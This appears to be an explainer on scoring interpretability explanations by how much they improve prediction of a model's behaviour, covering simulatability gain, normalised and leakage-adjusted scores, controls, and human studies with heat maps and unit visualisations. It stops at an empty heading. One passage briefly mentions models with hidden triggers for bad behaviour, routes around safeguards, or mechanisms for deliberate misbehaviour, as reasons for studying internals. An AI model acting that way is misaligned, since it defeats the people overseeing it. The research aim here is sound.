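# Measuring interpretability explanations by how much they improve prediction of model behavior

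## What does it mean to judge an explanation by the predictions it allows?

Interpretability research tries to explain why trained AI models behave as they do. It has produced many kinds of explanation, and researchers still disagree about how to tell good ones from bad ones. One approach is to check whether someone with the explanation predicts the model's behavior better than someone without it.

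Suppose a bank uses a model to sort loan applications. An applicant earns $40,000 a year, owes $20,000 and made one late payment last year. The model outputs "refuse", with the explanation that debts above 40 percent of yearly income lead to refusal. A reader must then predict the output for a second applicant with the same income and debts but no late payment. This is hard without the explanation, because the late payment might have caused the first refusal. The explanation lets the reader predict "refuse", since the debts are still half of income. The bank then runs the model on the second applicant to check the prediction.

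A third applicant has the late payment but owes only $14,000, or 35 percent of income. The stated reason for refusal doesn't apply, so most readers would predict approval. But the explanation gives one condition that is enough for refusal and doesn't rule out others. If the model refuses this applicant too, those readers will have predicted wrongly even though the explanation was true.

### Models, predictors and the parts of a network

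The loan model is the *target model*, which somebody wants to explain and predict. The reader is the *predictor*, which can be a person or another AI model. (Papers also call the target the "reference model" or "task model", and the predictor the "simulator".) *Simulatability* is how well a predictor can predict what the target model will do on a given input. A predictor can guess correctly from common sense without using the explanation, so researchers measure the *simulatability gain*, which is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

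Many target models are neural networks. A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which outputs a number called its *activation*. A language model processes text in word-sized pieces called tokens, and every neuron has an activation at every token. Most neurons stand for more than one thing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes single neurons as responding to several different kinds of input.

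A common remedy is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train to rewrite the target model's activations as a combination of a few entries, called *features*, from a large dictionary. One of the autoencoders in Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, has 131,000 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Nothing in the training makes these features readable, because it rewards only accurate reconstruction, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. A person or a language model has to look afterwards at the text on which a feature is active and describe the feature.

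Explanations of a target model can therefore look very different. Attribution methods score how much each part of the input contributed to the output, and a display highlights the parts with the largest scores, such as the debt field on the loan form or a patch of pixels in a photograph. Other explanations are reasons written by the target model itself or by a separate model. A feature description is a phrase about something inside the network, for instance "words for movement or change, often a return to an earlier state". An account of a mechanism describes the intermediate steps, including which quantities the network computes and how it combines them into an output.

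An explanation can be *local*, covering one decision, or *global*, covering a general pattern. The sentence about debts explains one refusal but reads like a rule for everyone, so the predictor has to judge how far to trust it beyond that case.

### From stepping through a model to predicting it

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an early and strict definition of simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This requires the model itself to be small enough and does not involve explanations. Linear models and decision trees, which many people regard as inherently interpretable, therefore do not qualify automatically. A linear model with thousands of inputs is too large for a person to work through, and a compact neural network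 might be easier to follow. Lipton treated after-the-fact explanations, such as captions and heat maps, separately and warned that they can be plausible but misleading.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned simulation into an experiment for testing explanations. The most direct test of an explanation is to watch doctors or lawyers use it in their real work, which is expensive. The cheapest is to compute a stand-in for clarity, such as how few variables a model uses, with no people involved. They placed experiments with ordinary people on simplified tasks between these two, and two of their examples are still used. In *forward simulation*, a person is given an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person is also given the model's output and must say what would have to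 change for the model to give a different one. For the refused applicant, the person would work out how far the debts have to fall.

In forward simulation, the right answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong. If the loan model refuses people who would have repaid, a good predictor should predict that it will refuse them.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed the counterfactual version. They show people an input that has already been edited, called a *counterfactual input*, and ask them to predict the model's output, because predictions are easier to collect in bulk than inventive edits. The questions about the second and third loan applicants have this form. Hase and Bansal also saw a flaw in forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim had described it. Many explanations contain the output they are meant to explain ("refused because…"), so a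 reader can copy the answer without learning anything about the model, a problem called *leakage*. Asking about a different input from the one explained prevents the simplest form of leakage.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the edited-input version with two patients whom a language model assesses for heart disease. The patients differ only in age, and the model gives them different answers, so age must have affected its assessment. If an explanation of the first answer omits age, it lacks the information a predictor needs to anticipate the second.

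### Four things to predict

So far the predictor has had to name the target model's *output on a new input*. This is the most familiar thing to predict, and it applies to chatbots as well as loan models. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) imagine a chatbot whose explanation reads, in effect, "I refuse a request if and only if it contains the word 'bomb'". That would be a poor policy, but the explanation, if accurate, would be very useful, because an auditor could work out which harmless requests the chatbot will refuse and which dangerous ones it will answer.

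A description of a neuron or feature predicts its activations on new text. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 writes a short description of each neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. To test a description, a predictor uses it to estimate how active the neuron is at each token in a passage. The *explanation score* measures how well these estimates match the real activations. A description can correctly predict when a neuron is active without explaining what the activity does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, and might be either preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences.

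Separating those possibilities requires predicting the *effects of interventions*. An intervention changes an activation inside the target model while the model runs, and an *ablation* is an intervention that removes or flattens the activation. Šekrst and Geld take their example from work on Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model should answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and one account of how it does this is that a "Texas" feature becomes active along the way. If that account is right, suppressing the Texas feature and putting a California feature in its place should change the answer to "Sacramento", and any other city would be evidence against the account.

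Some features have a simple explanation only in terms of their effects on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that causes the target model to produce words related to reputation, although the texts on which it is active have no simple property in common. A description of about four words would be enough to predict what happens when someone turns this feature up, while predicting when it is active would require a complicated one.

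The remaining target is *behavior on out-of-distribution inputs*, meaning inputs that differ in kind from the model's training data or from those on which researchers found the explanation. Strictly, this is a condition on the inputs, and the predictions could be of outputs, activations or effects. It is a separate target because an explanation may fit familiar cases by coincidence. OpenAI cautioned that a description that scores high under its own method may capture only a correlation and may do badly on unusual text.

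Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a task in which a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. An account of the mechanism is simple to state. The network checks whether the price is above the lower bound, checks whether it is below the upper one, and answers yes if both hold. Now replace the dollar signs with lira signs. The right answer stays the same, but the model may start to make mistakes. Their idea is to look inside the network for the same intermediate steps on the new input, and to expect a correct answer if those steps are there. What they predict is thus whether the answer will be correct, which is less than predicting the answer itself. (Confusingly, they give the name "counterfactual simulation" to one of their own methods, which transplants activations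 from one run of the network into another and involves no reader of explanations.)

### Plausible, faithful, useful

An explanation can improve prediction without being convincing or true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They think confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the forecast. A third property, *predictive usefulness*, is how much an explanation improves a predictor's forecasts of the model's behavior.

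In the loan example, an explanation can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose the model's decision actually depends on the applicant's postcode, and people with heavy debts mostly live in a few districts. The explanation about debts then misstates the cause, but a reader who relies on it will still predict most decisions correctly. It is unfaithful but useful, though it will give the wrong prediction for someone with large debts who applies from a wealthy district. A letter citing a short employment history might sound reasonable without being faithful or helping the reader predict the next decision. A printout of every parameter and multiplication would be completely faithful, but no human reader could predict anything from it.

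Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that explains a language model's answers by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would get better at deciding which answers to trust, because the explanations for wrong answers look silly, even though the highlights contain no information about the model's reasoning.

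Asking people what they think of an explanation is no use for measuring its faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether it matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes-or-no. An explanation is an approximation that leaves things out, so it will differ from the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

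Whether a prediction test measures faithfulness is something researchers describe differently. Mayne and colleagues say it does, on the principle that a faithful explanation ought to help an observer predict the model on related inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) presents simulatability as a shift of attention away from internal faithfulness and towards usefulness to whoever reads the explanation. The postcode case favors the more cautious wording. A varied enough set of test applicants would expose the false explanation, but a set drawn from the bank's usual customers might never do so. (Whether good prediction amounts to understanding is a further dispute.)

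### Why a test that can fail

Prediction is a good test mainly because an explanation can fail it. "The model weighs the applicant's overall financial health" fits every decision the loan model could make, so reading it doesn't help a predictor. By contrast, an approval for someone who owes half a year's income would count against the 40 percent rule.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field made too few claims that could be proven wrong, and they partly blamed visualizations. A heat map over a cat's ears makes viewers feel they understand the model's output, whether or not the ears affected it. They repeat an example in which a neuron responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the image that most activates this neuron may produce a plain gray square, and nobody who saw the square would predict that the neuron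 responds to static.

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They also distinguish two meanings of "prediction". In machine learning, a prediction is any output of a model, such as the loan model's "refuse". In science, it is an expectation that follows from a theory and that the facts may contradict, such as the reader's forecast about the next applicant.

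Which predictions matter depends on what someone must decide. A rejected applicant needs to know what to change, or whether to contest the rejection. Lipton thought that a legal right to explanation would be of little use unless the reasons were falsifiable and people could dispute them. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Hase and Bansal name deployment, debugging and model design as decisions that simulatability could inform. For debugging, the effects of interventions matter most, because an engineer who wants to repair a fault by editing a feature must know what else the edit will affect.

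A company about to release a model worries mostly about situations that nobody has tried. Lee and colleagues suggest using knowledge of a model's internals to write difficult test cases before release. Sharkey and colleagues argue that no finite set of behavioral tests can capture everything a model will do, and they hope that understanding its mechanisms will help developers foresee hidden triggers for bad behavior or ways around its safeguards. The most ambitious prediction they discuss is that a network contains no mechanism that would make it misbehave deliberately, which would cover every input. They think a strong version of that claim needs substantial progress both in taking networks apart and in describing the pieces.

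## How should the improvement in prediction be calculated?

The simplest score for an explanation is the share of predictions that its readers get right. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses such a score and calls it precision. If a language model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should infer that it will also say penguins can fly. Precision is the fraction of such inferences that match the model's answers.

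Chen and colleagues count only the questions for which the explanation implies an answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions about general knowledge, this removed about 40 percent of the test questions. An explanation that applies to very little can have perfect precision under this rule, so they also report generality, which is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions.

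GPT-4's explanations reached a precision of 81 to 84 percent on StrategyQA, but that figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Random guessing would be right half the time, and a person who saw only the original question and answer might do much better. Chen and colleagues found that bad explanations score worse. When they forced the model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent. This comparison does not show whether a sensible explanation improves prediction more than no explanation.

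### Subtracting the baseline

Suppose the loan model refuses 80 of 100 test applicants. A predictor who always answers "refuse" is right 80 times. If the explanation raises the number of correct predictions to 86, the simulatability gain is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

The size of the gain depends on what the predictor already knows in the baseline. In their standard baseline, Mayne and colleagues show the predictor the original question, the target's answer to it and the new question, then add only the explanation for the comparison. They also tried a weaker baseline, in which the predictor sees only the new question, so the measured gain includes what the predictor learns from the answer as well as from the explanation. The smallest model in the Qwen 3 family gives the same answer to almost everything, so a predictor learns a lot from seeing one of its answers. This model's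 explanations looked like the most helpful in the family against the weaker baseline, but they were the least helpful against the standard one.

The improvement also depends on the predictor. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave the same explanations to a weaker and a stronger AI predictor. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for the weaker one and about 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve.

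Normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which Mayne and colleagues introduced, tries to correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

NSG is the share of the baseline's errors that the explanation removes, after subtracting any new errors it causes. A rise from 80 to 86 correct predictions out of 100 removes a net 6 of the baseline's 20 errors, so the NSG is 0.30. A rise from 60 to 66 also removes a net 6 errors, but out of 40, so the NSG is 0.15. An explanation that allows perfect prediction scores 1, and one that makes no difference scores 0. Misleading explanations score below zero, and the score can fall well below −1. For example, if accuracy drops from 80 to 50 percent, the NSG is −1.5.

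Dividing this way makes predictors easier to compare but doesn't remove all the differences between them. In Mayne and colleagues' experiments, the predictor with the lowest baseline improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent, and the one with the highest improved from 79.4 to 84.2. The first gain is two and a half times the second, while the NSGs are closer, at 0.34 and 0.23. Perhaps the errors that remain at a high baseline are harder to remove, whereas NSG treats all errors as equally easy to remove.

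NSG is also noisy when the baseline is high, because a small denominator magnifies sampling error. If accuracy on 100 cases rises from 60 to 66 percent, the NSG is 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15, and one more correct answer in the baseline would have made it 0.13. If accuracy rises from 95 to 97 percent, the NSG is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40, but one more correct answer in the baseline would have made it 0.25, and one fewer would have made it 0.50. At a baseline of 100 percent, the NSG is undefined. It is safer to average the accuracies over many questions before dividing, as Mayne and colleagues do, and to choose test questions that the baseline predictor often gets wrong.

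### When the explanation gives the answer away

A gain can still come from leakage, where the explanation gives away the target's output. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied leakage in tests that ask for the target's output on the same input that was explained. They wanted to know whether the rest of a leaking explanation helps, and they did not want to discard every explanation that leaks, since ordinary explanations tend to mention their conclusion. They estimated that explanations written by people leak about 85 percent of the time in a dataset of commonsense questions and about 97 percent of the time in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

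Their predictor, a small language model, makes three predictions for each case: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough to get the output right, they count the case as leaking. They then calculate the gain from adding the explanation to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking cases, and give the two groups equal weight:

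Leakage-adjusted simulatability = ½ × (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. Accuracy rises by 20 points on those 80 cases, which is 16 more correct predictions, and falls by 10 points on the other 20, which is two fewer. The raw average gain is 14 points. The adjusted score is (20 − 10) ÷ 2 = 5 points, because the loss on the non-leaking cases counts as much as the easier gain on the leaking ones.

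The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the commonsense questions, a predictor was right 92.3 percent of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1 percent of the time with explanations written by people. The adjusted scores were −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for the people's. On the sentence task, the predictor was right 93.7 percent of the time with another model's explanations, but their adjusted score was −15.8 because the ones that did not leak tended to mislead the predictor.

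Equal weighting means that a handful of cases may determine half the score. In the example above, one extra correct prediction among the 20 non-leaking cases raises the adjusted score by 2.5 points, while one among the 80 leaking cases raises it by about 0.6. The test for leakage is also rough. With only two or three possible outputs, a predictor will sometimes guess right from an explanation that reveals nothing. The test can miss real leaks too. When Hase and colleagues judged 600 cases themselves, they found leakage in 87 of the 214 that their predictor had classed as non-leaking.

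Chen and colleagues ask about a changed input, which removes much of the problem but not all of it. If the target usually gives the same answer to the changed input, a predictor can still copy the leaked answer and be right. Mayne and colleagues' baseline avoids this because the predictor already has the original answer, so seeing it again doesn't improve the prediction.

### Which inputs to test

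Choosing different test inputs can raise or lower the score even if the explanations stay the same. If each new applicant differs from the first in only one detail, the test can't show whether an explanation captures how details combine. For example, the loan model might ignore a late payment unless the applicant also has large debts. An explanation that omits this would still predict the model's decisions correctly if the test only edited the payment record of someone with small debts.

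Other edits produce inputs that make no sense. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method that changes one concept at a time, it produced an executive with an entry-level salary and a patient in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. It is unclear what a model's answer about such a patient would show, because the explanation was about patients who could exist.

Some questions test what the target knows instead of how it reasons. Chen and colleagues included one among the examples they gave to language models for writing more questions. The target has answered that a bee hummingbird could not balance a scale with a pea on it, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1. The new question is whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. The explanation contains nothing about dollar bills, so the predictor has to guess what weight the target will assign to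 one. A dollar bill weighs about a gram, and a target that uses that figure should answer "yes". A target that uses a different figure could apply the reasoning it had stated and answer "no", and the explanation would score lower because of a fact it didn't cover. Mayne and colleagues use this case to argue that test inputs should stay close to the original. Chen and colleagues knew of the problem but thought it would take too long to find out what the target knows for every question, so they told people to fill the gaps with their own knowledge.

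Mayne and colleagues avoid invented edits by taking both inputs from real datasets. The two patients, employees or bank customers in each pair differ in at most two recorded features. But when they raised this limit, up to five features, the NSG for the one target they tested fell steadily.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) starts from surprising behavior instead. An AI agent searches a target model's responses, mostly to real user conversations, for something unexpected, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. A predictor has to say whether an edit like this will change the behavior. Edits that made little difference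 were also plausible enough for the agent to try, so the predictor can't dismiss them as silly.

Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and compared several ways of altering questions. Adding background facts to a question raised the stronger predictor's baseline to 63 percent, compared with 41 percent for the weaker one. They think this left the stronger predictor little room to improve, although 37 points is still a fair amount. They regard alterations that yield larger gains as more informative tests. That makes sense for telling good explanations from bad ones, but choosing questions because the gains on them are large will overstate how much explanations help in general. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's users and developers should decide which inputs they care about. For the bank, these would be the kinds of applicants it expects, plus any it is especially worried about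 treating wrongly.

### Targets that vary at random

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a target may answer the same question differently on different runs. If it refuses an applicant in 80 of 100 runs, the best possible prediction is "refuse", and that prediction is wrong 20 times. This randomness limits average accuracy over the test inputs, however good the explanation is. If the baseline is 80 percent and the limit is 92 percent, the highest possible NSG is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60, so a measured score of 0.30 would be half the maximum.

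Mayne and colleagues estimated the ceiling by running two targets many times on each question and considering a hypothetical predictor that always names the most frequent answer. Its NSG would be 0.78 for Qwen3-32B and 0.91 for Gemma-3-27B, while the actual scores were both about 0.35. Randomness therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall. The ceiling for a real reader is probably lower, since no explanation of readable length could convey the most frequent answer to every question. Karvonen and colleagues likewise point out that the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them. They don't know the ceiling in their own test, so they compare methods by how much each improves on the same baseline.

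Repeated runs also help determine the right answer. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as changing the behavior if the behavior's frequency moves by at least 50 percentage points, count it as making no real difference if the frequency moves by 15 or less, and drop everything in between. They also filter out behavior that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a slight rewording. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses the same procedure to make training data, with 10 responses per prompt and cutoffs of 50 and 10 points for many of its edits. Collecting fewer responses takes less compute but makes the estimates noisier. For a behavior that occurs half the time, the difference between two samples has a standard error of about 13 points with 30 responses each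 and about 22 with 10. A shift of 50 points is therefore almost four standard errors with 30 responses, but only a little over two with 10. Dropping the middle cases makes the labels more reliable, but the results then apply only to edits with a large effect or hardly any.

### Single answers or probabilities

Scoring each prediction as right or wrong doesn't work when an explanation is about uncertainty. Mayne and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a self-driving car must kill one of two equally large groups, and GPT-5.2 explains that it picked one "arbitrarily". If that is true, its choice should vary from run to run, so a single answer can't confirm or refute the explanation. They suggest running the target model repeatedly to estimate its probabilities, or reading them directly where possible, and comparing them with the predictor's.

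Probabilities can also show effects that don't change the model's answer. If a late payment raises the chance of refusal from 55 to 95 percent, it clearly matters, even though "refuse" was already the more likely output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that some researchers now test faithfulness in a similar way, by measuring how much an edit shifts the target's probabilities instead of checking whether its answer changes.

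The predictor's own probabilities can be informative in the same way. Someone who moves from 55 to 90 percent confidence in the right answer has learned something, but their accuracy stays the same. Karvonen and colleagues therefore ask for a probability that each edit will change the behavior, and report AUC alongside accuracy. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen edit that changed the behavior received a higher probability than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the order matters, AUC still works for a predictor that is overconfident about everything. Scores that use the size of the probabilities, such as the squared distance between forecast and outcome, require a predictor whose 70 percent forecasts come true about 70 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues' predictor did not meet that standard, so they scored its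 answers as right or wrong. Scoring answers this way is better whenever the probabilities are unreliable, and it loses little information if the target nearly always gives the same answer.

### Controls

The first control is a baseline without an explanation, which should otherwise match the main condition. If the same people predict first without the explanation and then with it, practice alone might raise the second score. An AI predictor also needs limits on its access to the target model. Karvonen and colleagues let theirs read the target's activations but not change them or run edited prompts, because it could use either method to find out the answer instead of predicting it.

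A gain over this baseline may still have little to do with the target's reasons. Without explanations, all five of Mayne and colleagues' predictors too often expected the target to change its answer. One of them did so in 35 percent of the cases where the answer in fact stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18 percent. A note reading "this model's answers are fairly stable" might have achieved some of that. (Hong and Roth worry about the opposite habit, in which a predictor just repeats the original answer.)

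Giving the predictor a shuffled explanation, one that the same target wrote for a different input, helps detect such effects. Its style and length are typical, but its content belongs to another case, so any remaining gain comes from general hints about the task or the target. Researchers can swap descriptions between features for the same purpose. Sun reports a similar problem with a test of faithfulness that makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its written reasoning, to see whether its answer changes. Later work found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled content could also change the score substantially.

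An explanation from another source is harder to beat, because it addresses the same case and may be just as sensible. Mayne and colleagues use explanations from a model outside the target's family that gave the same answer. They also exclude predictors related to the model that wrote the explanation, in case models can use explanations from their own family more easily. These borrowed explanations produced most of the improvement that the targets' own explanations did, so a gain over no explanation is weak evidence that a model's explanation contains information available only to that model.

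Suppose a predictor correctly predicts the target model's decisions on 80 of 100 loan applicants with no explanations, 81 with explanations shuffled among the applicants, 84 with another model's explanations, and 86 with the target's own. Of the six additional correct predictions, one comes from having any explanation to read and three more from having a sensible explanation of the right case. Only the last two depend on the explanation coming from the target, and a difference of two in 100 could easily be chance.

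## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Sometimes. In experiments with human participants, explanations have raised accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on some tasks and not at all on others, and a method that works on one task can fail on the next. Most of the experiments use image classifiers or models that work on tables of data. (Hong and Roth also tested people on the reasons that language models write for their own answers, which are a different kind of explanation.)

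### Five methods on reviews and incomes

In 2020, Hase and Bansal tried to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions of a model's behavior. Their participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The study used two models, one that labeled sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative and one that used personal records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

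They compared five methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the target's behavior around one input, and shows how much each word or attribute counts for or against the output. Anchor looks for a rule that nearly guarantees the output, such as the presence of a certain word. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that ends in a different output. Prototype points to the most similar case in a stored set of examples, and Composite combines the other four. (Prototype is also a classifier in its own right, so people in that group were predicting a slightly different target.)

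In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the target's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and, from memory, predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input twice, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one on the screen. The target was wrong on half of the forward test inputs, so someone who gave the true answer every time would score 50 percent.

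Without explanations, participants predicted correctly about 63 percent of the time on the reviews and 71 percent on the income records. Only two of the gains were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income records, and Prototype raised it by nearly 10 points on the counterfactual tests. On the reviews, no method changed accuracy by more than 4 points. Although Composite combined the other four methods, it raised accuracy by about 4 points on the reviews and barely at all on the income records.

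The margins of error were around plus or minus ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The two successes are also weaker evidence than they look, because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would pass the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. They tested five methods on each dataset, then regrouped the same responses by type of test.

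Two of the test questions show how an explanation can help or fail. One reviewer wrote that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the target model labeled the review positive. The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had marked as positive, so a reader could infer that the label would stay the same. With LIME or Prototype explanations, 5 of 6 predictions were right, up from 3 of 6. For another review, Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive label. The edit changed that word to "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't indicate that the label would flip to negative. Similarly, the 40 percent rule doesn't help predict the decision for the third loan applicant, whose debts are below the limit.

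### Where to look and what to look for

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heat maps from six attribution methods on image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 people online and kept about 720 after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output on seven new images without heat maps. While studying, each group of about 30 people saw heat maps from one method, heat maps unrelated to the classifier, or no heat maps.

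Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted similarly shaped leaves into two plant families, which is hard for people who aren't botanists. The third tried to tell kit foxes from red foxes and was often wrong. The table gives the average percentage of participants' predictions that were correct over the three rounds, for three of the six methods and the two control groups.

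| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Grad-CAM | 82 | 83 | 54 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
| Saliency | 66 | 85 | 60 |

Grad-CAM gained about 21 points on the huskies and wolves, an NSG of 0.54. The best methods gained about 10 points on the leaves, and none of the six methods helped with the foxes. Saliency was among the best methods for the leaves and among the worst for the huskies.

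Colin and colleagues think heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which part of an image matters but not which feature of that part. If the map highlights snow behind the animal, the classifier's rule is obvious. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether their width, their shape or something else decides the output. Colin and colleagues also found that heat maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports their explanation. But the evidence comes from only three tasks, and the foxes may be difficult for other reasons.

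They also checked whether more faithful heat maps were more useful. A common test of faithfulness is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the classifier's confidence falls. Heat maps that did well on this test were no more useful to people, and if anything were slightly less useful.

That result could mean that faithfulness doesn't matter to readers, or that other differences between the methods hid its effect. To distinguish these possibilities, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, built heat maps whose correctness they could set. Their 200 participants saw charts of a wandering line that contained a hidden peak or valley. A simulated classifier answered A for a peak and B for a valley. A heat map highlighted part of the line, covering 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the hidden shape depending on the participant's group. After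 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the classifier's answers for 20 new charts, with the heat maps still visible.

Average accuracy was 69.0 percent with fully correct heat maps, 62.5 percent at 85 percent overlap, 54.4 percent at 70 and 52.5 percent at 55. Guessing would give 50 percent. Correctness therefore matters when nothing else changes, but accuracy doesn't rise steadily with it. Going from 55 to 70 percent overlap made no meaningful difference, so a developer who improves a method's correctness score over that range might not help anyone. It is unclear from the data whether the difference between 85 and 100 percent was real.

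The fully correct heat maps marked exactly the right part of the line, so a reader who knew to look for a peak or a valley there could have answered most questions. Of the 51 people who saw these maps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 charts right, but many of the others stayed near chance. This fits the account of the foxes, because people again saw where to look but had to work out the rule themselves. Baer and colleagues had no group without heat maps, so they can't tell whether the poor ones misled people or just didn't help. The unrelated heat maps in the table suggest that the poor ones just didn't help, since the unrelated maps changed accuracy by only 2 to 4 points and sometimes raised it.

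### Which image activates the unit?

Other experiments ask people to predict activations inside an image classifier. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that barely activate it. Here, a unit is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of the image. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activates the unit strongly. The examples were either real photographs or synthetic images, which a program makes by adjusting pixels until the unit's activation is as high as possible. Supporters of synthetic images expected them to isolate what the unit responds to, whereas a photograph usually includes other things, such as the rest of the dog when the unit responds to dogs' eyes.

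Participants predicted more accurately with real photographs than with synthetic images. In a first experiment with 10 people, accuracy was 92 percent with photographs, 82 percent with synthetic images and close to 50 percent with no examples. In a second experiment with 23 people, accuracy was 91 percent with photographs and 72 percent with synthetic images. When participants saw only one example image, accuracy fell to 73 percent with a photograph and 64 percent with a synthetic image. People with experience of neural networks did no better than beginners.

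Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to 767 units in nine image models. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks. For every model, people predicted more accurately with photographs, at around 80 percent, than with synthetic images. Newer or larger models were no easier to predict than one from almost a decade earlier.

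An accuracy of 80 or 90 percent is limited evidence that people understood the unit, because the task was as easy as possible. One photograph was among those that activated the unit most strongly in the whole dataset, and the other was among those that activated it least. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, taken from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped steeply with real examples and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Seeing what activates a unit most apparently does little to help people predict how it responds to more ordinary images.

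In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another weakness in the test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which contain almost no information about what activates it. Participants still did better than guessing, scoring 60.0 percent on units from one model and 53.6 percent on units from another, presumably because the weakly activating examples let them rule out the wrong photograph. The first model had looked easier to interpret in the 2023 experiment, at 83 percent against 80, but subtracting each model's score with these uninformative examples puts the second ahead.

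In their new test, participants see photographs with heat maps of where a feature is active, along with a synthetic image. They then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to be active, so there is no wrong option to eliminate. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six image models, and 377 people passed the quality checks for this and a related task. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score ranged from 71 to 86 depending on the model. The answer key is itself a heat map from an attribution method, although scoring the clicks with a second method left the models in roughly the same order. The chance level was calculated rather than measured with people who had no explanation, and someone who always clicked on the main object in the picture might beat it.

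### What people can guess unaided

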